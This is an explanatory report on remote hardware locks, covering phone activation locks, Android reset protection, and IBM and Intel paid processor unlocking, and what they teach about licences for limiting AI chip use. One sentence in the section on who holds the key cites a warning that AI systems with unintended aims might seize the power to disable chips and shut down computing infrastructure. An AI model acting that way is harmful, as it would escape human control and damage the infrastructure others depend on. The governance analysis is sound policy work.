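# Remote Hardware Locking: Activation Locks, Paid Processor Features and Their Lessons for Limiting the Use of AI Chips

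## What a remote hardware lock is and what it needs

A remote hardware lock lets someone at a distance decide whether a device, or one of its functions, will work. Phone makers use these locks to deter theft. Server makers use them to sell machines with some processors or functions switched off, which the buyer can pay to switch on later. This practice is called capacity on demand. More recently, researchers and policy analysts have proposed similar locks for AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

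When a thief erases a stolen iPhone and starts setup, the phone requests an activation certificate from an Apple server just after the Wi-Fi selection screen. If the owner had turned on Activation Lock, which ties the phone to the owner's account, the setup program prompts for that account's details. According to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, setup cannot continue without a valid certificate.

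A company that owns a server with an Intel Xeon processor might want faster data compression. The processor already contains the circuits for this, but they are switched off. Until recently, Intel sold access to them under the name Intel On Demand. TechSpot reported that the programme's public code repository was archived in November 2025. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes the steps for the buyer. The buyer ordered the function, read the number that identifies the individual processor, entered it on a website with a code from the order, and downloaded a file called an activation key. The function worked once the buyer had installed the key and switched the power off and on again.

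The phone's certificate and the server's activation key are both signed permissions, short files that only the issuer can produce. The device checks the file before continuing.

People who work on AI policy look to these systems because advanced AI depends on physical chips, and governments that restrict the sale of those chips have little control over them afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report on American export controls from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, says that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has a chip once it has left the country. A lock would stay with the chip after export. An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), argues that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already contain many of the necessary features. Other proposals refer to the two cases above.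 *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens periodic authorisation of AI chips to the remote deactivation of a lost iPhone, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Intel On Demand as a real-world precedent. The AI version is usually called an operating licence, which is a signed licence that a chip needs to keep working and that its owner must renew.

### The parts of a lock

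Each device carries a unique identity number so that the issuer of a permission can identify a single device. The number need not be secret. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence for AI chips that could arrive as an update to firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts it and controls its hardware. In that design, the owner can read the chip's number in order to quote it when applying for a licence, but should find it very hard to change. Some chips also hold a secret of their own. Apple (2024) describes a random key fused into each chip during manufacture, which neither Apple nor its suppliers ever see. The device uses this key to tie stored data to itself.

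A remote hardware lock needs a root of trust, which is a key or piece of code fixed in the chip at manufacture that the person holding the device cannot rewrite. Every later check depends on it. In Apple's devices, the root of trust is the Boot ROM, start-up code built into the silicon that no update can alter. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes wiring the issuer's public key into the circuit itself, so that nobody can misconfigure it after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

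The device starts up in stages from the root of trust, and each stage runs only if the previous one has verified its signature. This process, called secure boot, is essential to the lock because the check for a permission is often itself firmware, and an attacker could otherwise load a version without the check. Firmware that the maker signed before adding the lock still has a valid signature, so the device also refuses firmware below a minimum version number, which can only go up. This safeguard is called rollback protection. Petrie points out that if the maker ever signs a flawed release, any chip whose minimum is still below that release can keep running it indefinitely.

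A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The issuer keeps the private key and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature belongs to the message but cannot produce a new one, and changing a single digit of the message makes the check fail. This suits a lock well because the person it may have to stop has the device. The device holds only the public key, so someone who takes the chip apart finds nothing they can use to sign a permission. If the issuer and device shared one secret key instead, anyone who extracted it from the device could forge permissions. The circuitry is also small. Petrie cites a design for ECDSA, a common signature algorithm, with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

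The device also has to retain its minimum firmware version when the power is off and, in many designs, a record of which permissions it has already used. Ordinary flash memory is not secure enough, because an owner could copy the contents, use up a licence, then write the old contents back and use the licence again. Signing the record would not help, because the old record's signature would still be valid. Designers therefore use one-time fuses, tiny links in the chip that change in one direction only, or non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) that outsiders cannot write to. The supply of fuses is limited, and Petrie guesses that an existing AI chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. With a hundred bits, and one bit per licence, a chip with a working life of five years could accept a new licence about every 18 days. For a new chip that takes a licence every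 day for five years, Petrie allows 2,000 bits.

The chip can use that memory to keep a counter, which guards against reuse of licences. The issuer numbers the licences, and the chip accepts only a number higher than any it has used. A nonce, a number used once, also guards against reuse but needs no lasting memory. The device draws a long random number, sends it with its request and accepts only a reply that contains it. Petrie puts the chance that a 128-bit nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 10⁻²⁵. With a nonce, the device has to ask for a licence and wait for an answer, whereas an owner can store numbered licences in advance. Issuers may not want owners to do this, since an owner with a stockpile can carry on for some time after the issuer stops granting licences.

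Somebody has to run the server that issues permissions. It holds the private key and a record of who may have what, but it does not need a live connection to the device. For chips with no internet connection, Petrie suggests that the owner could collect the identity numbers and email them to the regulator. The private key is the most sensitive part of the system because whoever steals it can issue unlimited valid licences, and if every copy were lost, devices that depend on renewal would stop working permanently. Petrie's precautions include backups in several places, special hardware for storing keys, and a rule that several independent parties must sign together.

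Last, the lock needs a point where a missing permission blocks something. On an iPhone, this is the setup program. On a Mac it comes earlier, in the start-up code, which will not load the operating system. In Intel's processors, the paid function itself stayed off. Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across an AI chip, each of which would perform a necessary step, such as routing data, and stop when its allowance runs out. The location matters because if a chip can do useful work by a route that avoids the check, the lock fails even when every signature is valid.

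### Proof from the device

Before granting a device anything, an issuer may want evidence about it, for instance that it runs the current firmware. Remote attestation provides this evidence in a signed report, which proves a chip's identity and the state of its firmware to a distant party. The distant party first sends the chip a nonce. The chip computes short fingerprints of the firmware it has loaded, signs them and the nonce with its own private key, and sends back the result. The distant party checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer has on record for that chip.

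In Petrie's firmware design, a regulator could ask in this way for proof that a chip has raised its minimum firmware version and that its owner has used earlier licences instead of hoarding them. Intel's documentation for On Demand (2022) describes a similar service that a remote party could use to verify the record of licences on a processor.

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor, where even the operating system should not be able to read or alter what runs inside. Intel's Software Guard Extensions, one of the functions sold through On Demand, lets a program set aside private regions of memory, called enclaves, for this purpose. CNAS thinks such environments could be useful in AI regulation, because an outside party could trust a report from inside one, say on how much computation a training run used, without the chip's user handing over code or data.

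### One exchange, step by step

Suppose that a device with the identity number 7302 has a locked function, and that its chip holds the issuer's public key.

1. The device draws a random nonce, say 58291 (a real one could run to 39 digits), and sends the server the pair (7302, 58291).
2. The server looks up device 7302. If the owner is entitled to the function, the server writes the message m = (7302, 58291, unlock), computes the signature s = Sign(private key, m), and returns m and s.
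3. The device runs Verify(public key, m, s). It also compares the identity number in m with its own, and the nonce in m with the one it drew.
4. If all three checks succeed, the device unlocks the function and discards the nonce. Otherwise the function stays locked.

Apple's software updates work much like this, as its *Secure software updates* explains. The device sends its chip number, a nonce and fingerprints of the software it is about to install. The server checks the fingerprints against the versions that Apple still permits, adds the chip number and signs the result. The device verifies the signed result when it starts up. Apple can therefore retire an old version of its operating system by no longer signing it.

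Each check in step 3 blocks a different attack. Without the signature, anyone who can get a message to the device can unlock it by copying the two numbers from the request and adding the word "unlock".

Without the nonce, someone could reuse a temporary permission indefinitely. An owner with a one-month licence could record the server's reply in January and replay it in February, and a thief could do the same with a reply recorded before the theft. This hardly matters for a function the buyer has paid for outright, since replaying the permission on the same processor unlocks nothing new.

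The identity check is the least obvious of the three. In a scheme with numbered licences and no nonce, leaving it out would let an attacker use a single licence on thousands of chips, as Petrie warns. A random nonce prevents this reuse, because the reply fits only the device that generated the nonce, but the server cannot tell which device that was. Someone with a stolen device could submit its nonce under the identity number of a device in good standing, and the reply would unlock the stolen one. Including the identity number in the signed message prevents this, because a reply obtained under another device's number does not match and the stolen device stays locked.

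### Four design choices

Locks built from these parts can differ in what they do when no valid permission arrives. A device that fails closed stops working, while one that fails open carries on. If a chip runs until the issuer sends an "off" signal, its owner can keep it running by blocking the signal, since the owner controls what reaches the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore treats an expiring licence as the only reliable form of remote off-switch. Petrie reaches the same view by considering chips in unknown places, behind shielding and without an internet connection. However, failing closed can also stop legitimate users' machines when a network link breaks. As a remedy, Petrie proposes making each licence valid for days and planning emergency routes for delivering licences, down to carrying a storage device by hand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms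 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows a chip with an expired licence to run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

A permission can also be permanent or renewable. Intel's licence format allowed for both one-time and metered upgrades. The issuer keeps some control over the device only if the permission is renewable, which requires a way to measure when it runs out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests writing an expiry into the licence. If that expiry is a date, the chip needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. Petrie counts clock cycles instead, and gives an example licence for 10¹⁵ of them, which would last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

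A remote lock can disable a whole device or only some of its functions. Activation Lock makes the whole phone unusable, whereas On Demand withheld a few functions and left the rest of the processor running. Both approaches exist as proposals for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers a licence for any use of the chip and a licence for particular training runs only. The narrower lock interferes less with ordinary work, but it has to distinguish one kind of computation from another. Petrie's firmware design doesn't have to do this because it locks the whole chip.

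The remaining choice is whether the owner, the maker or the state holds the key. One party can hold the signing key while another decides whether to unlock the device. Apple's server issues the activation certificate, but in the ordinary form of Activation Lock the owner's password releases the phone. In the organisation-linked form, an employer or school controls the lock through its device-management service. With On Demand, the seller decided, and it unlocked features in return for payment.

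For AI chips, CNAS would have the manufacturer or a regulator renew the licence, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* raises the possibility of requiring signatures from all or most of a group of governments. Petrie would rather not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because they might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity, but sees no harm in their servers distributing the licences. CNAS recalls an awkward precedent for state control, the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that malicious actors, or even AI systems with aims their developers did not intend, might gain the power to disable chips and use it to shut down computing infrastructure.

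## How lost-device locks work in phones and computers

Apple introduced Activation Lock in 2013 to discourage phone theft. It turns on automatically when an owner enables Find My, the service for locating a lost device. Apple's *Security and privacy for iPhone and iPad* explains that the company's activation servers then keep a record linking the device to the owner's account. Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) to a House of Commons committee states that over 90% of the company's UK users have enabled Find My.

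Because that record is on a server, erasing the device does not remove the lock. The owner can also release a device remotely. Apple's *How to remove Activation Lock* explains that someone who sold a phone and forgot to unlock it can remove the phone from their account on the web, even if it is offline.

### Where the lock takes effect

On an erased iPhone or iPad, the lock stops only the setup program, and the operating system itself starts as usual.

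Macs with Apple silicon, the processors that Apple designs itself, apply the lock before the operating system loads. Each of these Macs needs a LocalPolicy, a signed file that specifies which version of macOS the machine may start and with what security settings. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside the main chip, signs this file with a key that Apple's servers certify. This certification gives Apple control over an erased machine, such as a locked Mac that a thief has erased and switched on.

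1. The Low-Level Bootloader (LLB), an early stage of the start-up code, looks for a valid LocalPolicy. There is none, so it starts recoveryOS, a small repair system, instead of macOS.
2. recoveryOS contacts the activation server to get an activation certificate. Since the Mac is locked, the screen prompts for the account details of the person who turned on the lock. The thief gets no further.
3. If the owner enters those details, the server issues the certificate. The Mac uses the certificate's key to obtain a second one, the RemotePolicy certificate, which sets conditions that every LocalPolicy from this Mac must meet.
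4. The Secure Enclave signs a new LocalPolicy and attaches the second certificate. The LLB checks both and loads macOS.

One of the conditions in step 3 is the Mac's identity number. According to Apple's *LocalPolicy signing-key creation and management*, this stops one Mac from signing a LocalPolicy for another. A Mac that its owner has reported lost cannot get the certified key.

Older Macs with Intel processors and Apple's T2 chip, a separate security processor, have a simpler version. The T2's firmware checks directly for a valid activation certificate. Without one, the start-up firmware loads recoveryOS, which contacts the server and prompts for the owner's account details in the same way.

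### A device that is already running

None of these locks requires regular permission from the server. An iPhone needs its certificate to get through setup, but afterwards it can work offline for months. A Mac with Apple silicon checks its LocalPolicy every time it starts, but the file and the values needed to check it are stored on the machine, so the check doesn't need a connection.

To stop a device that is already running, the owner has to send it a command. On an iPhone, this command is Lost Mode, which locks the screen and suspends the payment cards. On a Mac, Find My can revoke an existing permission to start macOS. Each LocalPolicy contains fingerprints of nonces, and the nonces themselves are stored in a secure memory component. According to Apple, Find My can make the installed operating systems inactive by deleting those nonces. The old LocalPolicy still has a valid signature,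 but it no longer matches anything in the secure memory, so the LLB does not load macOS. Restoring the file from a backup would not help. recoveryOS has its own nonce, which Find My leaves in place so that the owner can still start recoveryOS and enter the password.

This method can revoke a permission that has no expiry date, but only if the command reaches the Mac. A thief can prevent that by keeping the Mac offline, just as the owner of an AI chip could block an "off" signal.

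A check at activation works against theft because most thieves have to erase the device, which then runs the check when it is set up again. They cannot use a locked phone without its passcode, and a phone that shows someone else's lock screen is hard to sell. A company that has legitimately set up its AI chips has no such reason to erase them. If a government later wanted to stop the company from using those chips, a lock like Apple's would not do so, but an expiring licence would.

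### Releasing a lock without the owner's password

People forget passwords and leave jobs, so Apple provides several ways to release a lock without the account holder. Employers and schools have the most control. They manage their devices through a device-management service, which applies settings to many machines at once, and they can choose between two forms of the lock.

With an organisation-linked lock, the service contacts Apple's servers directly to lock or unlock a device, and the employee does not have to do anything. The service creates a bypass code and sends it to Apple with each request. If this fails, an administrator can enter, on the locked device itself, the username and password of the account that connected the service to Apple's management portal.

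A user-linked lock ties an organisation's device to an employee's personal Apple account, so the organisation could lose the use of the device when the employee leaves. Apple therefore disallows the lock by default on supervised devices, over which an organisation has extra control. Before allowing it, the management service has to collect and store a bypass code that the device generates. On an iPhone or iPad, the service has 15 days from the start of supervision to do this, and after that nobody can retrieve the code. An administrator can later use the code remotely, or type it into the password field on the lock screen and leave the username blank. An administrator can also release either form of lock in Apple's portal if the organisation registered the device there beforehand.

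The bypass codes work like spare keys. Apple advises organisations to secure them, back them up regularly and take copies when they switch management services. The issuer of AI chip licences would also have to keep its signing key safe and backed up, but the risk would be on a much larger scale, since a stolen bypass code opens only one device.

Private owners who have lost access to their account can ask Apple to remove the lock by sending proof of purchase. Apple opened a web page for these requests in 2021. According to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests* (2021), the applicant must own the device, and it must not be in Lost Mode or managed by a business or school. The form asks for the date and place of purchase and a picture of the receipt. According to a reply in *Documents needed to remove Activation Lock* (2025), a thread on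 Apple's user forum, the document must include the serial number or another number that identifies the device, and users report that Apple typically insists on an original receipt.

At this point the lock depends on whether Apple can tell a real receipt from a forged one, and signatures and secure boot don't help with that. Any operating licence for AI chips would also need a procedure for lost credentials and mistaken refusals, and people could try to cheat that procedure with forged evidence.

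### Stolen passcodes

For years, thieves had an easier way around Activation Lock because Apple accepted the device passcode, usually six digits, in place of the account password for turning off Find My and clearing the lock. Thieves would watch someone type the passcode in public and then take the phone. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) recounts how they could then turn off Find My, read saved passwords and empty bank accounts. They could also erase the phone and sell it as new. They didn't need to attack the cryptography because they had a valid credential.

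Apple responded in 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. It applies when the phone is away from familiar locations, such as the owner's home and workplace, and it adds two kinds of obstacle, which Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* sets out:

- Some actions require Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition, and the passcode no longer works as a substitute. They include using saved passwords, turning off Lost Mode and erasing the phone.
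- More serious changes also require an hour's wait and then a second face or fingerprint check. This applies to changing the account password or the passcode, signing out of the account, adding a new face or fingerprint, and turning off the protection itself.

The hour gives the owner time to find another device and mark the phone as lost. The owner cannot turn off Find My while the protection is on, so a thief with the passcode can no longer remove Activation Lock that way.

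By default, the passcode works as before in familiar places, so a colleague or flatmate who has seen it faces no extra obstacle unless the owner has set the protection to apply everywhere. If an owner's Face ID sensor breaks on a trip, the protection obstructs them much as it would a thief, because they cannot use the passcode instead.

At first, owners had to turn the protection on themselves. Apple told the Commons committee in June 2025 that it required this so owners would know how to manage the phone away from familiar places. Over 55% of eligible devices in the UK had it on, a higher share than worldwide. In March 2026, iOS 26.4 turned the protection on by default for ordinary users (Scripting OS X, 2026). An update in April seems to have done the same for phones that employers manage (MacRumors, *iOS 26.4.1 Includes These Two Changes for iPhones*, 2026).

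iOS 26.4 also repaired a flaw in the protection. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* acknowledges that someone holding the phone might have been able to open apps reserved for face or fingerprint access with the passcode alone.

### Locks on replacement parts

A thief can still take apart a stolen phone that nobody can reactivate. Apple told the committee that a phone's parts can together be worth more than the whole phone. In April 2024, Apple (2024) announced that it would extend Activation Lock to individual parts, and it began doing so that autumn.

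The lock on iPhone parts depends on calibration. After a repair, a program on the phone called Repair Assistant uses an internet connection to install calibration data for the replacement part. If the phone detects that the part came from a device with Activation Lock or Lost Mode on, it notifies the customer and restricts the calibration. Apple (2025) lists the Face ID sensor, display and battery among the linked parts on the iPhone 15 and later models.

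The penalty for using a locked part is usually mild. According to Apple's evidence to the committee, the part still functions in another iPhone of the same model, but some features suffer. Face ID and Touch ID do not work for unlocking or payments until their parts have been calibrated. Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* warns that the camera on the iPhone 18 Pro does not work at all until someone finishes the repair or restores the phone. Finishing the repair may be impossible without the previous owner's account details. Apple also refuses warranty service for locked parts and does not accept a phone containing one for trade-in.

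A lock can reduce what a component does without disabling it, which resembles the proposal to let an AI chip with an expired licence run at reduced capacity. This probably deters some buyers of phone parts. Whether it would deter a buyer who only wants computing power depends on how much capacity remains.

### Android's factory reset protection

Android, Google's operating system for phones from many makers, has a similar lock called factory reset protection. It turns on when the owner adds a Google account to a phone that has a screen lock. Someone who resets the phone from the Settings menu must first enter the screen lock, so Android treats that reset as trusted and clears the protection. Anyone can also start a reset by holding down the phone's buttons, but the phone then cannot be used until someone enters the old screen lock or signs in to a Google account that was on it.

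Until 2024 this lock relied on the phone's setup program both to determine whether the protection applied and to enforce it, as a Google employee writing as Bigdogburr explains in *Enhanced Factory Reset Protection in Android 15*. This was a weakness because Google had designed that program to guide people through setup, not to keep attackers out. Most of the known tricks involved skipping the program, which left the attacker with a working phone. Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 blocks thieves from bypassing factory reset protection* (2024) describes years in which Google and phone makers kept closing these routes while people kept finding new ones.

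Android 15 moved the enforcement into the operating system. Willden's source code change, *Harden Factory Reset Protection*, uses a 32-byte secret. Android stores the secret in an area of memory that survives a reset and keeps a copy with the user's data. Whenever the phone starts, the protection is active until a program presents the matching secret. Normally, Android does this automatically using the copy, without a connection and without the owner noticing. An untrusted reset erases the copy along with the user's data, so the protection stays active until the owner's credentials release it. Until then, no program can overwrite the stored secret.

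In the old design, an attacker who skipped the check ended up with an unlocked phone, but in the new one the phone stays locked until someone presents the secret. While the protection is active, Android also blocks new Google accounts, new screen locks and new apps. The upgrade also stopped a developer setting from switching the protection off, as it could on Android 14 and older.

In 2025 Google previewed a further step. Android Authority inferred from a screenshot Google published that a phone that detects a skipped setup would require another reset and the previous owner's credentials. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports that Google has strengthened factory reset protection again in Android 17, the 2026 release.

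Android has also followed Apple in dealing with stolen passcodes. Google introduced Identity Check in 2025, which requires a face or fingerprint for certain actions outside trusted places. In Android 17, marking a phone as lost adds a biometric check to the passcode, so a thief who knows the PIN cannot get back in or turn off tracking. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) also announced that Remote Lock and Theft Detection Lock would be on by default on new Android 17 phones and on those that owners upgrade or reset. Remote Lock lets an owner lock the screen from a web browser, and Theft Detection Lock locks it automatically when the phone's sensors suggest someone has snatched it. Google first tried these defaults in Brazil, as Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues (2026) reported in *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates*.

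Android's lock, like Apple's, has authorised ways around it. An owner who cannot remember any account details can send a Samsung phone to an authorised service centre with proof of purchase, according to Samsung's *Google Device Protection on your Galaxy phone or tablet*. Organisations can name Google accounts that will unlock their phones after an untrusted reset. Microsoft's *Factory reset protection emails setting isn't enforced* warns administrators that a reset from the Settings menu, or a wipe from Microsoft's management service, removes this protection. An employee who knows the screen lock can therefore remove it by resetting the phone from Settings.

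### Blocking by network identity number

Mobile operators can block a stolen phone from their networks without relying on the phone's software. Every phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number that identifies it to mobile networks. Once the owner reports the theft, operators can put this number on a shared list and refuse service to the phone.

This happens on the network and does not change the phone itself. Even a phone that is running and fully set up loses its mobile service, without having to receive or obey any command. But it still starts and works over Wi-Fi. It also gets ordinary service from any operator that does not apply the list, which matters because London's Metropolitan Police found that thieves' buyers ship thousands of phones abroad.

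The police have therefore asked Apple and Google to deny their cloud services worldwide to any phone reported stolen. The Commons committee raised a related proposal with Apple, that makers should refuse to reactivate any phone whose IMEI has been reported stolen. That would turn a network block into an activation lock that works even if the owner had not turned on Find My. Apple told the committee in June 2025 that it had concerns about privacy and security but was now considering how to do it.

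By June 2026 the Metropolitan Police had begun sending Apple the identifiers of stolen phones, and Apple could report back whether anyone had tried to reconnect or reactivate them. The force has also asked the British government to prepare minimum technical standards that would make any phone stolen in the UK effectively unusable. Google now lets people read the IMEI from the lock screen on phones with Android 12 or later, so that police can check who owns a phone they have recovered.

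With this kind of lock, the account holder would no longer make the decision alone. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) says a false or mistaken report could lock an innocent person out of a working phone, which it considers a notable concern unless there is a transparent way to appeal.

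## Paid unlocking of server processors: design and sales record

With capacity on demand, a willing customer buys a machine that arrives with part of it locked, whereas a phone lock works against the wishes of whoever is holding the phone. Since at least 2012, IBM has sold mainframes (the large machines that banks and similar organisations use for heavy transaction work) and its smaller Power servers this way. Intel tried something similar with individual functions of its Xeon processors but seems to have given up.

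### IBM's inactive processors

IT Jungle's *Admin Alert* (2012) gives the example of a customer who buys a Power 720 server with eight processors, activates five and keeps three for future growth. According to *Capacity on Demand* (2017), IBM's guide to POWER8 servers, IBM sells processing capacity by the core, the part of a processor that runs a program's instructions. Customers can also buy memory that stays inactive until they pay to activate it.

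To activate a core permanently, the customer places an order. IBM uses the order and data from the server to generate a code for that one machine, and posts the code on a website, usually within a working day. The customer finds it by entering the server's type and serial number, then types it into the management console, a separate computer that controls the server. The core becomes available without a restart.

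If an active core starts to fail, the server can substitute an inactive one that the customer hasn't paid for, and the customer doesn't need a code for this.

Customers can also rent capacity. A trial lasts 30 days and is free. Under IBM's Elastic arrangement, the customer requests a number of cores for a set number of days and pays by the processor-day. A customer who already has five extra cores running and adds five more with 18 hours left in the current day pays for 5 × 18/24 = 3.75 processor-days for the new cores, which IBM rounds up to four. A third arrangement, Utility, suits short, unpredictable peaks. The server starts using extra cores automatically when the paid ones are fully busy, and counts their use in minutes.

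The mainframe versions follow the same pattern. IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025), which covers the z17 mainframe, describes permanent upgrades and several temporary ones. With On/Off capacity, a customer can temporarily use up to twice the capacity they have bought. With backup capacity, a company keeps reserved processors in a second mainframe and activates them if it loses the first. Customers can rehearse this in ten-day tests, and get one free test for each year of cover they buy.

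IBM introduced flexible capacity with its previous mainframe, the z16. It lets a customer move processor capacity it owns from one site to another. In IBM's example, a customer has three machines in Albany with ten active processors each and three in Buffalo with one each. To move its work to Buffalo, the customer raises the Buffalo machines to ten active processors and, within 24 hours, reduces the Albany machines to one. The customer can make up to twelve such adjustments to each machine in a year, and may not shift capacity to another country.

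IBM checks compliance through records kept by the machines themselves. Each mainframe in the scheme logs every change to its configuration and, if the customer has turned on automatic reporting, sends the record to IBM within 24 hours. Customers who prefer not to connect their machines export the data every month and upload it by hand. IBM also has an arrangement for mainframes that use On/Off capacity but cannot download their permissions from its support system. IBM can accept a monthly file because these are paying customers under contract, but a regulator who suspected the owner of an AI chip of cheating would want stronger evidence.

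### When a temporary term ends

Rented capacity is closer to an operating licence than permanent capacity is, because it expires. IBM handles expiry quite differently for different forms of rented capacity.

| Capacity | How long it lasts | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Power, trial | 30 days of running time | The server takes back the cores, if necessary at the next power-off |
| Power, Elastic | The number of days requested | Cores still in use keep running and IBM keeps charging, until the customer returns them or the server powers off |
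| Power, Utility | As long as the customer reports the minutes used and renews a yearly code | The server switches off the extra cores if a report is overdue |
| Mainframe, On/Off | Up to 180 days at first, with extensions | The extra capacity switches off at midnight GMT on the expiry date |
| Mainframe, backup | Up to 90 days in a real emergency | The extra capacity switches off automatically |

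With Elastic capacity, the lock fails open while the server is running. If a core is still doing work when its term ends, the server does not remove it, and charges continue to build up at the same rate. The lock fails closed when the server loses power, because the server then takes back everything whose term has ended. When it restarts, some of its partitions (separate sections that each run their own operating system) may not have enough licensed cores to start.

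Utility capacity has a stricter rule. The customer reports usage in minutes on IBM's website, receives a code as a receipt, and must enter that code on the server. A server with up to four inactive cores gives its first warning at 450 unreported minutes. The customer must then enter a code within 30 days of running time or before the count reaches 1,000 minutes, whichever comes first, or the server disables the extra cores. A customer who reports but does not pay loses the extra cores a little later, because the website stops accepting their reports and issuing codes.

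This is the closest IBM offering to the operating licences proposed for AI chips. The permission needs regular renewal, the server enforces the deadline, and the customer transfers the code to the machine, so the issuer never has to connect to it. Unlike under those proposals, however, a customer who misses a deadline loses only its spare capacity, because the processors it has bought outright keep working. The customer can also leave the scheme at any time and still have a working machine, which the owner of a licensed AI chip could not do.

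IBM also measures time differently on its Power servers and its mainframes. A 30-day Power trial counts only the time the server is on, so a customer cannot extend it by changing the date. Petrie's proposal to count a chip's clock cycles works on the same principle. The mainframe uses calendar dates, with a grace period for backup capacity. If the customer's permission expires while the backup processors are in use, they stay on for two more days, during which the customer can switch them off but cannot change their number.

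IBM's documents also describe a system similar to the numbered licence, for customers who share a pool of activations among several Power servers. IBM defines the pool in a signed file with a sequence number that rises at each update, and the management console rejects a file with a lower number than the last one. A server that restarts and cannot contact a console starts without its share of the pool, and gets it back when the connection returns. The console belongs to the customer, so a fault at IBM would not take the cores away.

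### How Intel On Demand worked

Intel applied the idea to functions within a single chip. It first called the scheme Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand, and offered it on the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors. Most of the functions for sale were built-in accelerators, special-purpose units that each take over one kind of work from the processor's cores. The following list draws on Intel's product page and Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024), a guide for buyers of Lenovo servers.

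| Function | What it does | How Intel sold it |
|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts and compresses data | Communications and Storage Suite |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes queued work among the cores | Communications and Storage Suite |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves and transforms data in memory, storage and networks | In versions of both suites |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries | Analytics Suite |
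| Software Guard Extensions, 512 GB | Gives programs private regions of memory | Security upgrade |
| Virtual RAID on CPU | Manages several storage drives as one | Separately, on the fifth generation only |

The buyer saw an order code, a website and an activation key. Intel's technical documentation describes what happened on the processor's side.

1. Software on the server writes an Authentication Key Certificate to the processor's non-volatile memory. This gives the processor the means to check licences. What it keeps is a 384-bit fingerprint of the key belonging to the server's maker.
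2. The software then writes a Capability Activation Payload. This is the licence itself, and it contains the processor's identity number and a list of the functions to switch on.
3. The processor checks the payload against the key from the first step. If the check fails, it rejects the licence and adds one to a count of failures.
4. If the check succeeds, the processor stores the licence. The functions become available after someone switches the server's power off and on.
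5. Anyone with access to the server's management software can read a state certificate, a record of the licences that the processor now contains.

The processor also has to authenticate the certificate in step 1, since otherwise an attacker could install their own key and sign any licence they liked. A separate counter records failures at that step. With a two-stage design like this, a chip maker can let other companies sign everyday licences without giving them its most valuable key. Licensing authorities for AI chips might want to separate their keys in the same way.

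Both failure counts have an upper limit that applies until the next power cycle, and each limit is a three-bit number, so it can't be higher than seven. Intel also had to allow for the memory wearing out, and the processor gives warnings when it has used 50, 75 and 90% of its permitted updates. Lenovo's list of error messages includes one for a processor with no space left. A buyer who installed two or three permanent licences would never have come near the update and storage limits, but a processor that took a new licence every day might. The same problem underlies Petrie's estimates of how many fuses an AI chip would need.

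Owners had to activate each processor separately. A server often has two processors, and each socket has its own licence interface. Lenovo requires every processor in a server to have the same On Demand functions, so the owner of a two-processor server had to read two identity numbers, obtain two keys and install both. An owner who acquired several keys for one processor had to install them in the order they were acquired.

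After installation, Lenovo invited the customer to upload the state report so that its records would match the machine, but did not require it. Intel's hardware supported remote attestation, which a seller could have used to demand proof of which features were switched on and how much they had been used.

### One-time and metered use

Intel offered the functions in two ways. Under the activation model, the customer paid once, either when ordering the server or later. Under the consumption model, the customer paid based on use, through a provider such as HPE, Lenovo or phoenixNAP, which rents out physical servers.

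Metered use required a second record, the meter certificate. It contained a main counter, which rose for as long as the processor had power and never fell, and a counter for each metered function. The counters normally measured time in seconds. If the main counter had risen by 2,592,000 since the last reading and the counter for one function by 864,000, the processor had been on for 30 days and the function had run up 10 days of charges. The certificate also contained the processor's identity number, so a customer could not pass off an idle processor's reading as that of a busy one.

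The meter described in Intel's documentation has counters and a way to read them, but it does not stop the function when use reaches a set amount. If a customer failed to report, the provider had to pursue the matter through the contract. Metered licences for AI chips would need a limit at which the chip stops running. IBM's Utility capacity has such a limit, so it is the better precedent in this respect, although its hardware is very different.

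### Could Intel take a function back?

On Demand could clearly unlock processor features for payment, but the documentation gives little sign that it could lock them against the owner's will.

Intel lists four commands for managing licences. One writes the key certificate, one writes the licence, and the other two read the state and meter certificates. Another command handles remote attestation. None of the five withdraws a licence. Lenovo's sample report for a server with two licensed processors lists the expiry date as not applicable.

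Two details mean that withdrawal cannot be ruled out. The processor keeps a marker beside each stored licence to show whether it is valid, and this marker could in principle exist so that it can be cleared. Each licence also has its own identifier, which Intel says could allow it to move from one processor to another. Moving a licence, rather than copying it, would involve switching off the function in the first processor.

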